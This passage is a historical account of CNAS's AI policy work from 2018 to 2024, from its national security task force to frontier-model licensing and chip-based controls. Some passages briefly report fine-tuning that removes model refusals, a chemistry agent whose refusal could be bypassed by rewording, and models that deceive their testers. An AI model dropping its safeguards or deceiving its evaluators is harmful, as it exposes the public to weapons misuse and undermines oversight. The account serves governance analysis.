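Danzig also reached people outside CNAS who were already thinking about much more powerful AI. At a seminar listed in the University of Oxford's *Technology Roulette*, he discussed the report with Allan Dafoe, director of the Center for the Governance of AI. The center studied AI that might change the world as deeply as the industrial revolution had. It was part of the Future of Humanity Institute, where one of the two researchers who led the writing of the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI worked.

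Danzig's project is linked to CNAS's later AI program more clearly by its funder, Open Philanthropy, than by any idea. Helen Toner, who investigated the first Danzig grant for Open Philanthropy, was also one of Scharre's co-authors on the malicious-use report. The Danzig grants may have made it easier for Open Philanthropy to fund CNAS's AI work later, because the two organizations had already worked together. But the grants went to an outside fellow with his own manuscript, and the later program had other authors and a narrower subject.

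## The task force on AI and national security, 2018 to 2023

On March 15, 2018, eleven weeks before Danzig's report came out, CNAS launched the Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and National Security as part of the Initiative. Danzig thought better technology would not by itself make the United States secure. The leaders of the Task Force worried more that the country would lose its lead in AI or fail to use it. They raised safety on the first day, but they mostly meant that AI used by the government, especially the military, should be lawful and reliable.

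Robert Work co-chaired the task force with Andrew Moore, dean of the School of Computer Science at Carnegie Mellon University. Paul Scharre was executive director, and Michael Horowitz, of CNAS and the University of Pennsylvania, was research director. CNAS (2018) listed 14 other members in its announcement. Five came from universities, including Ed Felten of Princeton and Kathleen Fisher of Tufts, who had spoken about safety at the 2017 summit. Others worked for the defense contractor BAE Systems, the network equipment maker Cisco and PNC Bank. Michèle Flournoy, the co-founder of CNAS, joined from the consulting firm WestExec Advisors.

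CNAS listed one member, Shivon Zilis, as affiliated with OpenAI, which would later build frontier models, and Neuralink, a maker of brain implants. A trade-press story on the launch, PYMNTS's *Washington Finally Takes AI Seriously*, instead described Zilis as a partner at Bloomberg Beta, a venture capital fund. Because Zilis held so many roles, Zilis's membership is weak evidence that anyone was speaking for OpenAI's concerns about advanced AI.

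The AI company SparkCognition was CNAS's partner in the project, and its founder, Amir Husain, sat on the panel. The company sold software to manufacturers and energy firms and was developing a decision-making tool with the Air Force. Husain told reporters that young companies found it very hard to win defense contracts and obtain security clearances. The Task Force hoped the government would make this easier, and Husain stood to gain if it did. The idea did not necessarily come from SparkCognition, since Work wanted the same thing and Eric Schmidt had complained about slow software purchases at the 2017 summit.

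### Five aims

According to CNAS's transcript of the launch briefing, Scharre gave the Task Force five aims:

- keep the United States a global leader in AI research
- give the federal government the contracting rules, tools and staff it needs to use AI
- prepare for malicious uses of AI by states and other groups
- make sure that the government's own use of AI for national security is "safe, responsible, robust, and transparent"
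- keep the country competitive as AI changes the economy and the nature of work

The task force's aim of addressing malicious uses of AI was broad enough to cover designing a pathogen with a model's help. Scharre's examples were Russian bots spreading disinformation on Twitter and small drones the Islamic State had fitted with explosives. Robert Work recommended the joint report on malicious uses from the month before.

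Scharre explained the aim on safety partly in legal terms, saying that military AI should comply with the laws of armed conflict and that AI for homeland security should comply with American laws and values on matters such as privacy. Work, speaking as a former deputy secretary of defense, defined safe and responsible use more narrowly, saying that for the panel it meant AI that operates within the laws of armed conflict. That definition leaves out accidents with lawful weapons, the subject of Scharre's 2016 study.

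In the announcement, Moore called for systems that leave "ultimate decision authority" with a person. Danzig soon questioned how much protection this offers.

China came up in almost every answer. Work said the panel would not treat AI as an arms race, but he called China "the pacing competitor," the rival the United States should measure itself against. Asked whether the United States was still ahead, he said it should act as though the two countries were even. Husain thought China could overtake the United States in about five years if nothing changed. He pointed out that China could deploy millions of surveillance cameras and train its systems on the data, with little concern for privacy.

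Safety was part of this comparison. Work expected democracies to keep people involved in decisions to use force, while authoritarian states might not. He cited a Soviet plan to link sensors and guided weapons in a fully automated system. Scharre was troubled that Chinese officials, unlike American ones, had made no public statements about using autonomous weapons responsibly. Both men saw the danger mainly in a rival's lower standards. Nobody at the briefing asked whether competition might lead the United States to lower its own safety standards, though the Initiative's research agenda included a race to the bottom in safety.

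### The question about a "movie death scenario"

Nobody used the word "superintelligence" at the briefing, and catastrophe caused by AI came up only once, when Daniel Cebul of Defense News said that Schmidt had recently put an "A.I. movie death scenario" one to two decades away. Cebul asked what the Task Force could do to ensure responsible development, and how much control people had over the technology.

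Scharre replied that current systems were powerful but brittle. They could learn the wrong thing or have biases, and an adversary could fool some of them with false data. If the government used image recognition to help screen airport baggage, for example, it would have to guard against such tricks.

Cebul had asked about something much larger, but the answer concerned the reliability of AI in government use. This does not show that Scharre thought a larger disaster impossible, since CNAS's press officer had just asked everyone to keep questions and answers short, and officials could already do something about brittleness. Still, neither Work nor Husain returned to the subject of a larger disaster. The only mass destruction that anyone else described was nuclear. Husain argued that America should invest, citing a Russian presentation that showed nuclear weapons over Florida. He also mentioned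 gene editing, but only as a field in which looser rules had helped China.

Work did address the fear of killer machines three months later, in his preface to CNAS's introductory report on AI. Films and novels, he wrote, had taught the public that intelligent machines would enslave people, as in *The Matrix*, or kill them, as in *The Terminator*. He added a newer fear, that machines would take people's jobs. He thought these dark visions needed to be balanced by hopeful ones, and he gave the Task Force the job of finding the right balance. He treated catastrophe largely as a matter of public opinion and did not propose that the panel find out how likely it was.

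Concern for credibility may have played a part. Scharre recalled in 2020 that, not long before, anyone who talked about AI in Washington would have seemed to have watched too many science fiction films. People who wanted officials to take AI seriously had a reason to avoid scenarios from those films. This is a guess about motive, but it fits how both men handled the subject.

### The blueprint of 2019

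Work expected the Task Force to last 18 months. Scharre told reporters that it might not issue its own report, because CNAS had chosen members with different views and did not want to make them agree on recommendations. The members would mainly advise on the reports that CNAS staff were writing, though Work still hoped for recommendations.

The fullest result was *The American AI Century*, a plan for national policy published on December 17, 2019. It was the Initiative's sixth report on AI. Scharre credited it to three members of his staff, Martijn Rasser, Megan Lamberth and Ainikki Riikonen, and thanked the Task Force for contributing, while Work described it as the joint product of the Task Force and CNAS's AI staff.

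The three authors made 25 recommendations, most of them about keeping the United States ahead in AI. They wanted the government to spend $25 billion a year on AI research by fiscal year 2025, about five times the 2020 level, which they put at roughly $4 billion for defense and nearly $1 billion for everything else. They proposed more visas for skilled workers and a new visa for foreign students who promised to work on AI in the United States for ten years. They also wanted better screening for spies, more money for agencies to adopt AI, and faster hiring of technical staff.

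Safety was a small part of the plan. In the chapter on norms, Rasser and colleagues sorted the risks of AI into misuse, accidents and structural risks. Accidents were harms from systems that behave in unexpected ways, and structural risks came from AI disrupting politics, the economy or society. Rasser and colleagues added that political, economic and social conditions can also affect how AI is developed, because competition may tempt developers to race to be first and take "shortcuts on safety." These categories are broad enough to include a catastrophe caused by a frontier model, but the chapter's examples were facial recognition and forged speech, which threaten civil liberties and public trust.

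Rasser and colleagues asked the government to work with researchers on AI safety and misuse, and said AI safety was a good subject for joint research with other countries. Their most concrete safety proposal was a federal subcommittee on standards and measurement, which would help write guidelines for agencies and private companies to assess the risk of misuse, accidents and structural harm from AI they develop or deploy. The guidelines would have covered developers of frontier models, but Rasser and colleagues used driverless cars and medical devices as their examples of why testing was needed. They set no budget for safety research within the $25 billion.

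They also did not address a tension in their own plan. If racing leads developers to neglect safety, a national effort to stay ahead could make the problem worse. At a public event for the report, Scharre said one reason to want the lead anyway was that it would let the United States shape how other countries use AI (CNAS, *Transcript from U.S. AI Strategy Event*, 2020). This argument is stronger for surveillance than for accidents. A leading country can set an example by refusing to spy on its citizens, but, as Danzig had argued, its lead does not prevent accidents.

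### Chips as a source of advantage

In their chapter on hardware, Rasser and colleagues proposed something close to compute governance, though for a different purpose. They urged the United States to join its allies in broadly restricting sales of chipmaking equipment to China, but wanted controls on finished chips to remain rare and aimed at particular companies, such as Huawei. Firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands held 90 percent of the world market for chipmaking equipment, and one Dutch company was the only supplier of the machines needed for the newest generation of chips.

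Restricting chipmaking equipment partly addressed Schmidt's doubts in 2017 about restricting AI, because few companies made the equipment and China could not easily replace it. But the proposed restrictions were meant to protect an American advantage. The proposals did not include using control of hardware to make AI development safer anywhere, including in the United States.

They also wrote that the computing power used in the biggest training runs was doubling every three and a half months, and that AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game *StarCraft II*, may have cost as much as $100 million. From this they concluded that universities and start-ups needed cheaper access to computers. Someone worried about frontier models could also have concluded that if only a few organizations can afford the most capable systems, governments can supervise them more easily.

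A week after the report, CNAS's *The United States Needs a Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2019) made the case to a wider audience for a national plan. It argued mainly that leading in AI would bring more economic, political and military strength in this century than leading in any other emerging technology.

### Shared members with a federal commission

At the 2018 briefing, Work said that a national response to AI had to start at the White House, perhaps with a special commission, and needed a partner in Congress. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (the Commission) through the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 and asked its members to review advances in AI and address the country's security and defense needs. Work and his co-chair both got seats, though nothing indicates that his remark led to the Commission's creation.

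According to NSCAI's list of its 15 members, Schmidt was chair and Work was vice chair. Senator Jack Reed, a Democrat, nominated Work, and James Mattis, then secretary of defense, nominated Moore. Jason Matheny, whose checklist for risky research Danzig had reprinted, was also a commissioner. Commissioner José-Marie Griffiths, president of Dakota State University, joined the Task Force in 2021.

The two bodies worked on much the same questions. In its interim report of November 2019, the Commission named five lines of effort: investment in research, the use of AI for national security, talent, protection of American technology, and cooperation with other countries. CNAS's blueprint, published six weeks later, covered all five. Work told the audience in January 2020 that CNAS staff, the Commission and the White House were in frequent contact.

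Work also explained that the Commission had deliberately left most recommendations out of its interim report and would save them for March 2021, while CNAS was free to publish detailed proposals at once and begin discussing them with Congress. He held senior roles in both, and through CNAS he could circulate ideas more than a year before the Commission could formally back them.

Lynne Parker, one of the Task Force's original members, had become deputy chief technology officer of the United States, a White House post, and spoke at the same event. Parker praised how well the report fitted the administration's plans but did not endorse the $25 billion. Parker said the government had not known until a few months earlier how much its civilian agencies were spending on AI research.

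CNAS, the Commission and the administration had so many people in common that their agreement is weak evidence that they were right. In a commentary on the interim report, CNAS (2019) found "a lot to like." When the final report came out, CNAS (2021) supported its call for swift action and warned that American supremacy in AI was not guaranteed. Neither piece was a fully independent review, because the Commission's vice chairman was on CNAS's staff.

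The Commission and CNAS also sounded alike on safety. Olivia Zetter, the Commission's director of research and analysis, told the January audience that everybody wanted "safe, reliable, robust, trustworthy AI" and discussed it as a matter of ethics. *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work's introduction to the final report, called for big decisions to speed up American innovation and defend the country against malign uses of AI. Both goals had been among Scharre's five aims in 2018. Work had become blunter about competition. In 2018 he had declined to call it an arms race, but now he told the audience, "We want America to win the AI technology race."

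### The new members of 2021

CNAS reorganized the Task Force in August 2021. Sarah Sewall, executive vice president for policy at IQT, an investment firm that serves U.S. intelligence agencies, joined Work as co-chair, and Moore was no longer listed. Rasser replaced Scharre as executive director. Scharre and Horowitz stayed on as ordinary members.

The panel had grown from 14 ordinary members to 31, according to CNAS (2021). Seven of the original 14 remained, and Husain, Zilis and Parker were among those who had left. The nine members CNAS announced that month included Charina Chou of Google and Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who had run the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Lockheed Martin, Leidos and Booz Allen, all large government contractors, also had people on the panel.

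Several members were much more involved in the debate about advanced AI than most of the 2018 panel had been. Miles Brundage, a lead author of the malicious-use report and now head of policy research at OpenAI, was one of the nine newcomers. Jack Clark and Rebecca Crootof, who had attended the Oxford workshop that led to the report, had joined since the launch, as had Jessica Cussins Newman of the Future of Life Institute, which worried about human extinction.

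Their arrival gave CNAS regular contact with people who followed frontier models closely, but it is poor evidence that the panel's purpose changed. CNAS said, in almost the same words as in 2018, that the Task Force would examine how the United States should respond to the national security challenges of AI. The announcement did not mention safety or catastrophe. A panel of 31 people from companies, universities and the military could include a few who worried about extinction without taking up the subject.

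### The end in 2023

The Task Force lasted about five years, far longer than the 18 months Work had expected. CNAS's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and National Security (2018–2023)*, a short web page marking the Task Force's end, gives no reason for the closure. The page lists a podcast series but no final report, which fits Scharre's early description of a panel that would mainly advise the staff.

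Two earlier events may have left the Task Force with less to do. The Commission, which had many of the same goals and the authority of Congress behind it, delivered its final report in March 2021. In August 2022, CNAS began the Safety and Stability project, which let its staff work on AI risk outside the Task Force. CNAS did not connect the closure to either event, and the dates alone are not enough to conclude that the new project replaced the Task Force.

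## From arms-race risk to the AI Safety and Stability project, 2019 to 2022

While the Task Force planned how to keep the United States ahead in AI, Scharre, its executive director, argued that the fear of falling behind was itself a danger. He first made this argument in *Killer Apps* (Foreign Affairs, April 16, 2019) and returned to it in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (June 29, 2021).

Scharre was warning of a race to the bottom in safety, the subject of a question in the Initiative's research agenda. He thought a mistaken belief was enough to start one, because a government that thinks a rival is about to field a new system has a reason to cut its own tests short. Weapons or hacking tools deployed too quickly are more likely to go wrong, and an accident between two hostile powers could start a war or widen one. Talk of an arms race makes this worse by encouraging governments to believe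 that their rivals are about to field new systems. In 2021 he also described a competition in speed, in which each side hands more decisions to machines to keep up with the other, until people can no longer control the fighting or end it.

Scharre denied that an AI arms race was under way, mainly on the basis of government spending. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* used the scholar Michael Wallace's definition, which requires military budgets to grow abnormally fast, by more than 10 percent a year. Bloomberg Government put American defense spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget. Even if that sum had doubled in a year, the total budget would have risen by less than one percent. Hardly any single technology could raise military budgets by 10 percent in its early years, so this part of the dispute is partly about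 how to define an arms race, and Scharre's warning about haste doesn't depend on the definition.

Scharre's best-documented case of haste is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under schedule pressure, the program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. In April 2000, that condition caused a crash that killed 19 service members. But the program manager blamed a funding deadline and did not mention a foreign rival, so the case is good evidence that militaries skip tests under pressure but weaker evidence that competition between countries makes them do it. Scharre also suggested that companies' rush to beat one another to market may have contributed to accidents with self-driving cars and airliner autopilots.

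The same reasoning would apply to companies that compete to release frontier models, but Scharre mentioned commercial competition only to explain what armies might do. In *Killer Apps* he wrote that there was "no need to fear a robot uprising" and that the real threat would come from people. He also asked the White House to spend more on AI safety research, but eight months later his staff's blueprint for national policy set no budget for it.

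### The International Stability project

CNAS pursued the argument through a separate project on AI and international stability (the International Stability project). According to CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and International Stability Project*, it ran for two years on a grant from Carnegie Corporation of New York and was meant to lay the foundation for a new field of study. CNAS named it and the Task Force as the two efforts that informed the Initiative. The Initiative therefore drew on the work of a Task Force whose members worried about losing the lead in AI, as well as a project concerned with the dangers of the race itself. Scharre had a leading role in both efforts.

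The project commissioned seven papers from outside authors. Most were on military subjects, such as nuclear communications and ways to deceive an army's AI. One argued that AI researchers needed norms for deciding what to publish. It was prompted by OpenAI's slow release of GPT-2, a text-generating model and forerunner of ChatGPT. CNAS had therefore commissioned at least one article about a general-purpose model three years before it launched the Safety and Stability project, though as part of a project on war and peace.

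Horowitz and Scharre wrote the main report after workshops in Washington, at Oxford and Stanford, and online. CNAS published it on January 12, 2021. *AI and International Stability* covers both AI that fails and AI that works as designed. For example, an uncrewed patrol boat might follow its programming and still cause a crisis because it can't interpret an order like "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war." If the boat has no radio link, nobody can call it back after a cease-fire.

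As a remedy, they proposed confidence-building measures, such as telling other countries how an army tests its AI or agreeing on how uncrewed vehicles should behave when they meet in disputed waters. One model was the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which regulated dangerous maneuvers by American and Soviet ships. A country can observe whether another country's drone follows agreed rules even though it cannot see the drone's code.

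Horowitz and Scharre offered these measures as ideas for study and acknowledged a serious drawback. A rival that learns to test its AI properly will have fewer accidents but also better weapons. They left governments to decide whether a reliable enemy system was worse than an accident-prone one. Danzig had been more willing to help America's opponents, partly because he was also thinking of pathogens and other hazards that cross borders.

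Horowitz and Scharre touched briefly on that wider concern in the 2021 report. They named biosecurity and cybersecurity as areas where the effects of AI deserved more study, and they suggested joint civilian research on AI safety. But they valued this joint research mainly as a way for hostile countries to practice cooperating, and compared it to the joint American and Soviet space mission of 1975.

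Their proposals quickly reached the Commission, whose final report in March 2021 included a chapter on the risks of military AI. At an event that week, recorded in CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021), Horowitz said he was pleased to see some of their ideas in it. The Commission's first measure was for the United States to affirm publicly that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. Scharre disclosed that he and Horowitz had both consulted for the Commission, and Horowitz said that neither of them was fully unbiased. CNAS and the Commission therefore overlapped on the risk chapter too, and their agreement about risk is no more independent than their agreement about competition.

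Another speaker, Kerstin Vignard of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, saw little chance of binding international rules on military AI. During the pandemic, some governments had refused even to join partly online meetings about autonomous weapons. Her account supports the choice of modest measures, but it also suggests that getting rivals to adopt them would be hard.

Open Philanthropy separately granted CNAS about $101,000 for an 18-month working group. Technical and policy experts from the United States, Russia, China and Europe were to investigate confidence-building measures for military AI. Open Philanthropy classed the grant under a much broader heading, potential risks from advanced AI. It may have expected that governments in a hurry would also handle more capable systems badly, but this is a guess.

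Unofficial talks like these are slow and nonbinding. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarizes the result of a later dialogue, in which American, Indian, European and Chinese experts took nearly two years to agree on 22 practices for testing military AI. Some of them may have been in the earlier group.

### The launch in August 2022

On August 17, 2022, CNAS (2022) announced the Safety and Stability project, a multi-year effort with funding from Open Philanthropy. It had three lines of effort:

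- anticipating, preventing and mitigating catastrophic AI failures
- improving the Defense Department's processes for making sure that its AI is safe, secure and trusted
- understanding and shaping opportunities for compute governance

Five CNAS research programs took part: Technology and National Security; Defense; Indo-Pacific Security; Transatlantic Security; and Energy, Economics, and Security. AI had belonged mainly to Technology and National Security, while the others had specialists on China, Russia, the Pentagon and trade controls. CNAS later listed two further lines of effort on the project's web page, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Stability*. These covered how China and Russia make decisions about AI, chiefly in their armed forces. Involving more programs gave the project more staff to draw on but did not in itself bring it closer to frontier models.

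In the announcement, Scharre called AI "powerful but brittle." He had described it similarly at the Task Force's launch in 2018 and called it powerful but unreliable in his 2019 essay. A brittle system works well under familiar conditions but fails abruptly when they change. Brittleness is a reliability problem, so it does not cover the pathogen case.

### What "catastrophic AI failures" meant

CNAS listed catastrophic failures as the first line of effort in its announcement. It did so three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the idea cannot have been a response to public excitement about chatbots.

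The rest of the announcement suggests a narrower subject. CNAS opened it by mentioning countries that were investing in AI for their military and intelligence services, and said the project aimed to improve safety and stability "in national security applications." In that context, a catastrophic failure would most naturally be something like a faulty warning system that sets off a nuclear war. Horowitz and Scharre had used "catastrophic" that way the year before, when they warned that minor battlefield mistakes could reach "catastrophic proportions" before people had time to intervene.

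CNAS defined the work more broadly on the project's web page. It wrote that more and more industries were adopting AI, that failure would have grave consequences in some uses, and that the project would consider both accidents and unauthorized use. This definition would cover an accident at a civilian power plant and might cover the theft of a frontier model. The page is undated, and CNAS was still adding publications to it in 2024, so the wording may have been written after the launch.

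Even the broader definition is about failure. Using a freely available model to plan an attack is not an accident or, in the ordinary sense, unauthorized use. Loss of control would fit better, since a system that resists correction has failed, but CNAS mentioned it in neither place. The first line probably left room for catastrophes from frontier models but was not yet about them.

Scharre's publicity for the project also kept to military subjects. On September 4, 2022, he gave an interview titled *AI and the Future of War* to the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk (ChinaTalk, 2022). The topics included why armies find AI hard to use, which weapons people have considered too horrible to use, and how supply chains can serve as a form of arms control. ChinaTalk introduced the interview with the words "AI safety is having a moment" and took its subtitle from a remark that the number of researchers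 in the field could easily double, and then double again. CNAS, which was hiring, sponsored that edition of the newsletter.

### Why compute governance reached further

Of the three lines of effort, only compute governance necessarily extended beyond military systems. Better testing at the Pentagon affects only the AI that the Pentagon buys or builds, and the work on catastrophic failures could also be limited to national security. But a data center full of advanced chips can train a targeting system, a chatbot or a model for designing drugs. Controls on the chips take effect before anyone has decided what the model will do, so they also affect civilian AI.

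CNAS's work on computing power applies most of all to the largest civilian models. Its web page justified the work on the grounds that the most advanced systems relied on ever-larger models, more data and more computing power. Private companies were by then building most of these systems, so CNAS had described frontier models quite well, although it did not use that term on the page. It also wanted to know which actions by governments and the private sector would make computing power easier or harder to control.

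Scharre and Megan Lamberth came to the subject of chips through arms control. In CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, published on October 12, 2022, they compared past attempts to restrict weapons, from poison gas to submarines, and asked why some succeeded. Simple bans tended to work better than complicated rules, and countries needed some way to see whether others were complying. Both conditions are hard to meet with AI. A ban on gas is easy to understand, but nobody can say exactly what a ban on AI would cover, since armies will use it for maintenance and paperwork as well as for weapons. A missile with advanced software may also look the same as one without it.

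They considered four ways around the problem of checking compliance. Inspectors could examine a weapon's software, but its owner could install a new version as soon as they left. Countries could instead limit features that are visible from outside, such as by banning all small armed drones, whether or not they use AI. They could set rules for how a ship or aircraft behaves. Or they could restrict the computing infrastructure that AI needs. Limits on size or behavior suit drones and ships, which other countries can observe, but they would not restrict a model running on a distant server. Chips, however, are physical objects, and their makers depend on equipment from a handful of suppliers.

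The project could now address civilian models through compute governance, but in 2022 the people working on compute governance still mostly had military purposes in mind. Scharre and Lamberth wanted to make arms control possible, and CNAS's trade specialists were following the Biden administration's new limits on chip sales to China, issued that October. Neither line of work depended on the belief that an American company's chatbot could cause a disaster.

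Controls on chips can affect who trains a powerful model, but they do little to prevent people from misusing it afterward, as in the pathogen case, because using a trained model takes far less computing power than training it.

### The project's first year

CNAS's early publications under the project continued the older agenda. *Sharper* (2022), a collection of CNAS's recent AI work published on October 19, two months after the launch, featured Scharre and Lamberth on arms control, a video by Scharre on the dangers of an AI race, and Robert Work's principles for using autonomous weapons. Its commentaries were about American investment in Chinese chip companies and the Commission's plan for competing with China. The collection included nothing on the risks of general-purpose models.

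The reading list on the project's web page allows a rough count for the following months. After two texts from 2021, CNAS listed 14 items up to and including a Netflix documentary on killer robots from July 2023:

| Main subject | Items |
|---|---|
| Armed robots, nuclear weapons and other military AI | 8 |
| Competition with China, including chips | 3 |
| Generative AI models | 2 |
| Surveillance in China | 1 |

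Two of the list's items, or one-seventh, are about generative models, which produce text or images. One warned that authoritarian governments could use such models for propaganda, and the other that hackers could take over AI assistants and steal their users' data. Both described real harms, but neither was about mass death or loss of control. A third article, on why the United States should work with China, mentioned the commercial rush that followed ChatGPT. Counting it would raise the share to about a fifth. CNAS chose the list itself, and most entries are short opinion pieces, so the count is a better measure of what CNAS emphasized than of how much work it did on each topic.

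The military items often revisited earlier subjects. Scharre explained the Pentagon's new directive on autonomous weapons, which replaced the policy he had worked on in 2012. Noah Greene, a research assistant on the project, wrote about keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons and used Stanislav Petrov as an example, as Scharre had in 2016. The work on chips treated them mainly as a means of pressure. One article argued that the United States should preserve its ability to deny China advanced chips because that ability was becoming more valuable.

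By contrast, five of the 11 pieces in a second collection, CNAS's *Sharper* (2023), concerned general-purpose models. CNAS published it on July 26 under the project's name. The contributors went beyond the project's own staff to include adjunct fellows and authors writing for other publishers, which may explain part of the difference, but timing probably explains more. Two of the five pieces responded to White House steps in May and July 2023, and a third, on regulating frontier models, was also new that July.

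The other six pieces covered military AI in China and Ukraine, chips, nuclear weapons and the risk of an AI catastrophe in China. Even "catastrophe" had no settled meaning. Greene used it for an accidental nuclear war, while Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley wrote that China's use of AI to persecute the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the Xinjiang region, was already a catastrophe. That harm resulted from deliberate government policy and did not depend on a frontier model.

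Work on military AI continued alongside the newer research. In May 2023, almost six months after ChatGPT appeared, Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* still dealt with military uses of AI. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) applied confidence-building measures to uncrewed vehicles in the Indo-Pacific, much as Horowitz and Scharre had proposed three years earlier.

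## Frontier models enter the program, 2023 to 2024

An early CNAS piece on ChatGPT, *China's Censors Are Afraid of What Chatbots Might Say*, came out on March 3, 2023, three months after OpenAI released the chatbot. It covered Chinese companies' rush to build rivals, the trouble these might cause the country's censors, and Beijing's hopes of leading in AI. The piece treated large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, as central to the future of AI but did not present them as a cause of mass harm. Staff on the Safety and Stability project began to present them that way over the next five months.

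### From a Senate hearing to a licensing proposal

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that AI could go "quite wrong" and asked the government to regulate increasingly powerful models. CNAS (2023) published comments from the project's researchers the next day. Josh Wallin, a fellow in the Defense program, wrote that the hearing showed the importance of useful regulation informed by experience with social media. Paul Scharre discussed the prospects for regulation with NPR the same day, in an interview on Boise State Public Radio's website (2023). Researchers on a project about national security applications were now commenting on rules for a commercial product, but their comments did not yet amount to a view on catastrophic risk.

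On May 30, 2023, Foreign Affairs published *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, in which Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley compared AI with nuclear power. People feared the arms race during the Cold War, but the era's worst nuclear disaster happened at Chernobyl, a civilian power plant with a flawed reactor, after its operators made a series of mistakes. It released 400 times as much radiation as the Hiroshima bomb. Scharre had written mostly about accidents on the battlefield. Drexel and Kelley still took autonomous weapons seriously, but their comparison shifted attention to accidents elsewhere, and they placed the danger in China.

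The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction risk the same day, so the article cannot have been a response to it. By June 10, a commentary in The Hill (2023) that CNAS also posted had cited the statement alongside policy proposals from Microsoft and Google.

On July 6, CNAS posted *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) about severe risks that the most capable models could pose to public safety. Its 24 authors included Tim Fist, a fellow in the Technology and National Security program, and the two people who led the writing of the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. Because so many of them were from outside CNAS, the paper is weak evidence of CNAS's priorities, but CNAS staff adopted its central definition within two weeks.

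In May 2023, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) invited the public to help shape a national AI strategy in its *Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Fist, Depp and Withers (2023) focused on frontier models in their comment, *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"*, which CNAS published on July 20. They defined these as general-purpose models whose abilities gave them "a meaningful chance of causing severe harm" to the public or to the country's security. They named weapons research, hacking, and deception or persuasion as the dangers.

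This comment best marks the start of the program's work on catastrophic risk from frontier models. All three authors worked at CNAS and wrote under the project's name, and the danger they described did not depend on a military developing or using the model. It also seems to be CNAS's first comment to the government on the subject.

Their proposals went well beyond the testing that CNAS had long recommended for weapons. Congress would create a regulator for frontier AI, and developers would need a license before any training run above a set amount of computation. They gave an example threshold of about 10²⁷ operations, as export controls count them. A training run that large would have cost around $100 million, so the requirement would have affected only a handful of companies. Data centers able to train such models would have to meet security standards and check who their largest customers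 were. Before release, outside experts would test a model for dangerous abilities.

Fist and colleagues wanted controls this early because a model is easy to copy and its safeguards are easy to remove. Someone who downloads a model can train it further, or fine-tune it, so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, sometimes for only hundreds of dollars. Fist and colleagues tried some of these "uncensored" models, which produced ideas for terrorist attacks. They also recommended that companies keep their models on their own servers, where they can monitor users and cut off access.

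They conceded that a threshold based on computation would become less effective over time, since better methods let developers reach the same abilities with less computation. Loss of control was a minor part of the comment, appearing mainly in advice to guard against models that deceive their testers and in notes on research into alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

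The project's staff returned to these points in CNAS's *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), published on July 24, a few days after seven companies made voluntary safety promises to the White House. Scharre called for binding rules. The companies had agreed to release a model's weights, the file of numbers needed to run it, only after considering the security risks. Scharre called this "a gaping hole," because an uncensored version of one of Meta's Llama 2 models had appeared online a day after the model's release. Fist suggested export controls on dangerous models themselves because of what they might enable users to do. In 2019, CNAS staff had wanted export controls mainly to protect an American advantage.

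### The argument for thinking smaller

*How to Prevent an AI Catastrophe*, published in Foreign Affairs on August 14, 2023, gave an example of such misuse. Chemists at Carnegie Mellon University had connected an AI system to a hypothetical laboratory and asked it to make various substances. The system worked out how to make ibuprofen from a two-word request. It also wrote instructions for a chemical weapon from the First World War, and it refused to make the nerve gas sarin only after looking up the compound's history online. The researchers thought a user could get around that refusal by rewording the request. The experiment is good evidence that safeguards were poor, but making a usable weapon takes much more than instructions. The Center for the Governance of AI also lists the article as its own research, another sign of how closely CNAS now worked with specialists in advanced AI.

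*To Avoid AI Catastrophes, We Must Think Smaller*, dated a month later, September 13, 2023, and published in The Messenger, is on the project's own list of publications. It accepted that advanced AI posed far-reaching threats but objected that the debate over regulation had become preoccupied with long-term, theoretical ones. Its main example was MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool. Researchers had reversed the tool's goal so that it searched for toxic molecules, and within hours it had generated thousands of possible chemical weapons.

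"Smaller" here referred to the AI system more than to the harm, since a chemical attack could kill a great many people. Fist and colleagues had used the same experiment in July to warn of what future general-purpose models might do. In The Messenger's commentary, it was evidence that a specialized tool was already dangerous. A licensing rule that starts at $100 million of computation would almost certainly miss a tool like MegaSyn. Fist had partly anticipated this point on July 24, when he wrote that narrow systems needed regulation too, but that promises from a few companies were useless because far more people could build such systems.

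The commentary overstated its case when it called such dangers "not theoretical." MegaSyn produced a list of molecules that a computer predicted to be toxic, and someone would still have had to make and use them. But the commentary was right that focusing on the largest models could leave an existing gap open. The project published both arguments without choosing between them.

Scharre also testified to Congress on October 19. CNAS lists the testimony as *Obstacles and Opportunities for Transformative Change*, a title with no obvious connection to frontier models, so the comment to OSTP is much better evidence of what CNAS staff were telling the government about them.

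### Controls built into chips

The first major report of 2024 was CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Fist and Caleb Withers, which came from the project's work on compute governance and appeared on January 8. According to the CNAS (2024) press release, CNAS produced it with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The idea that a chip could itself enforce rules after its sale was new for CNAS. A security module on each data-center chip would check for approved software and a current license, and stop the chip from working without them. Other hardware would let a company prove how much computation or which data it had used to train a model, without revealing the data.

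Aarne, Fist and Withers thought leading chip companies could build this in 18 months to four years. Many chips already had some of the necessary parts, but their makers had not designed these to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip.

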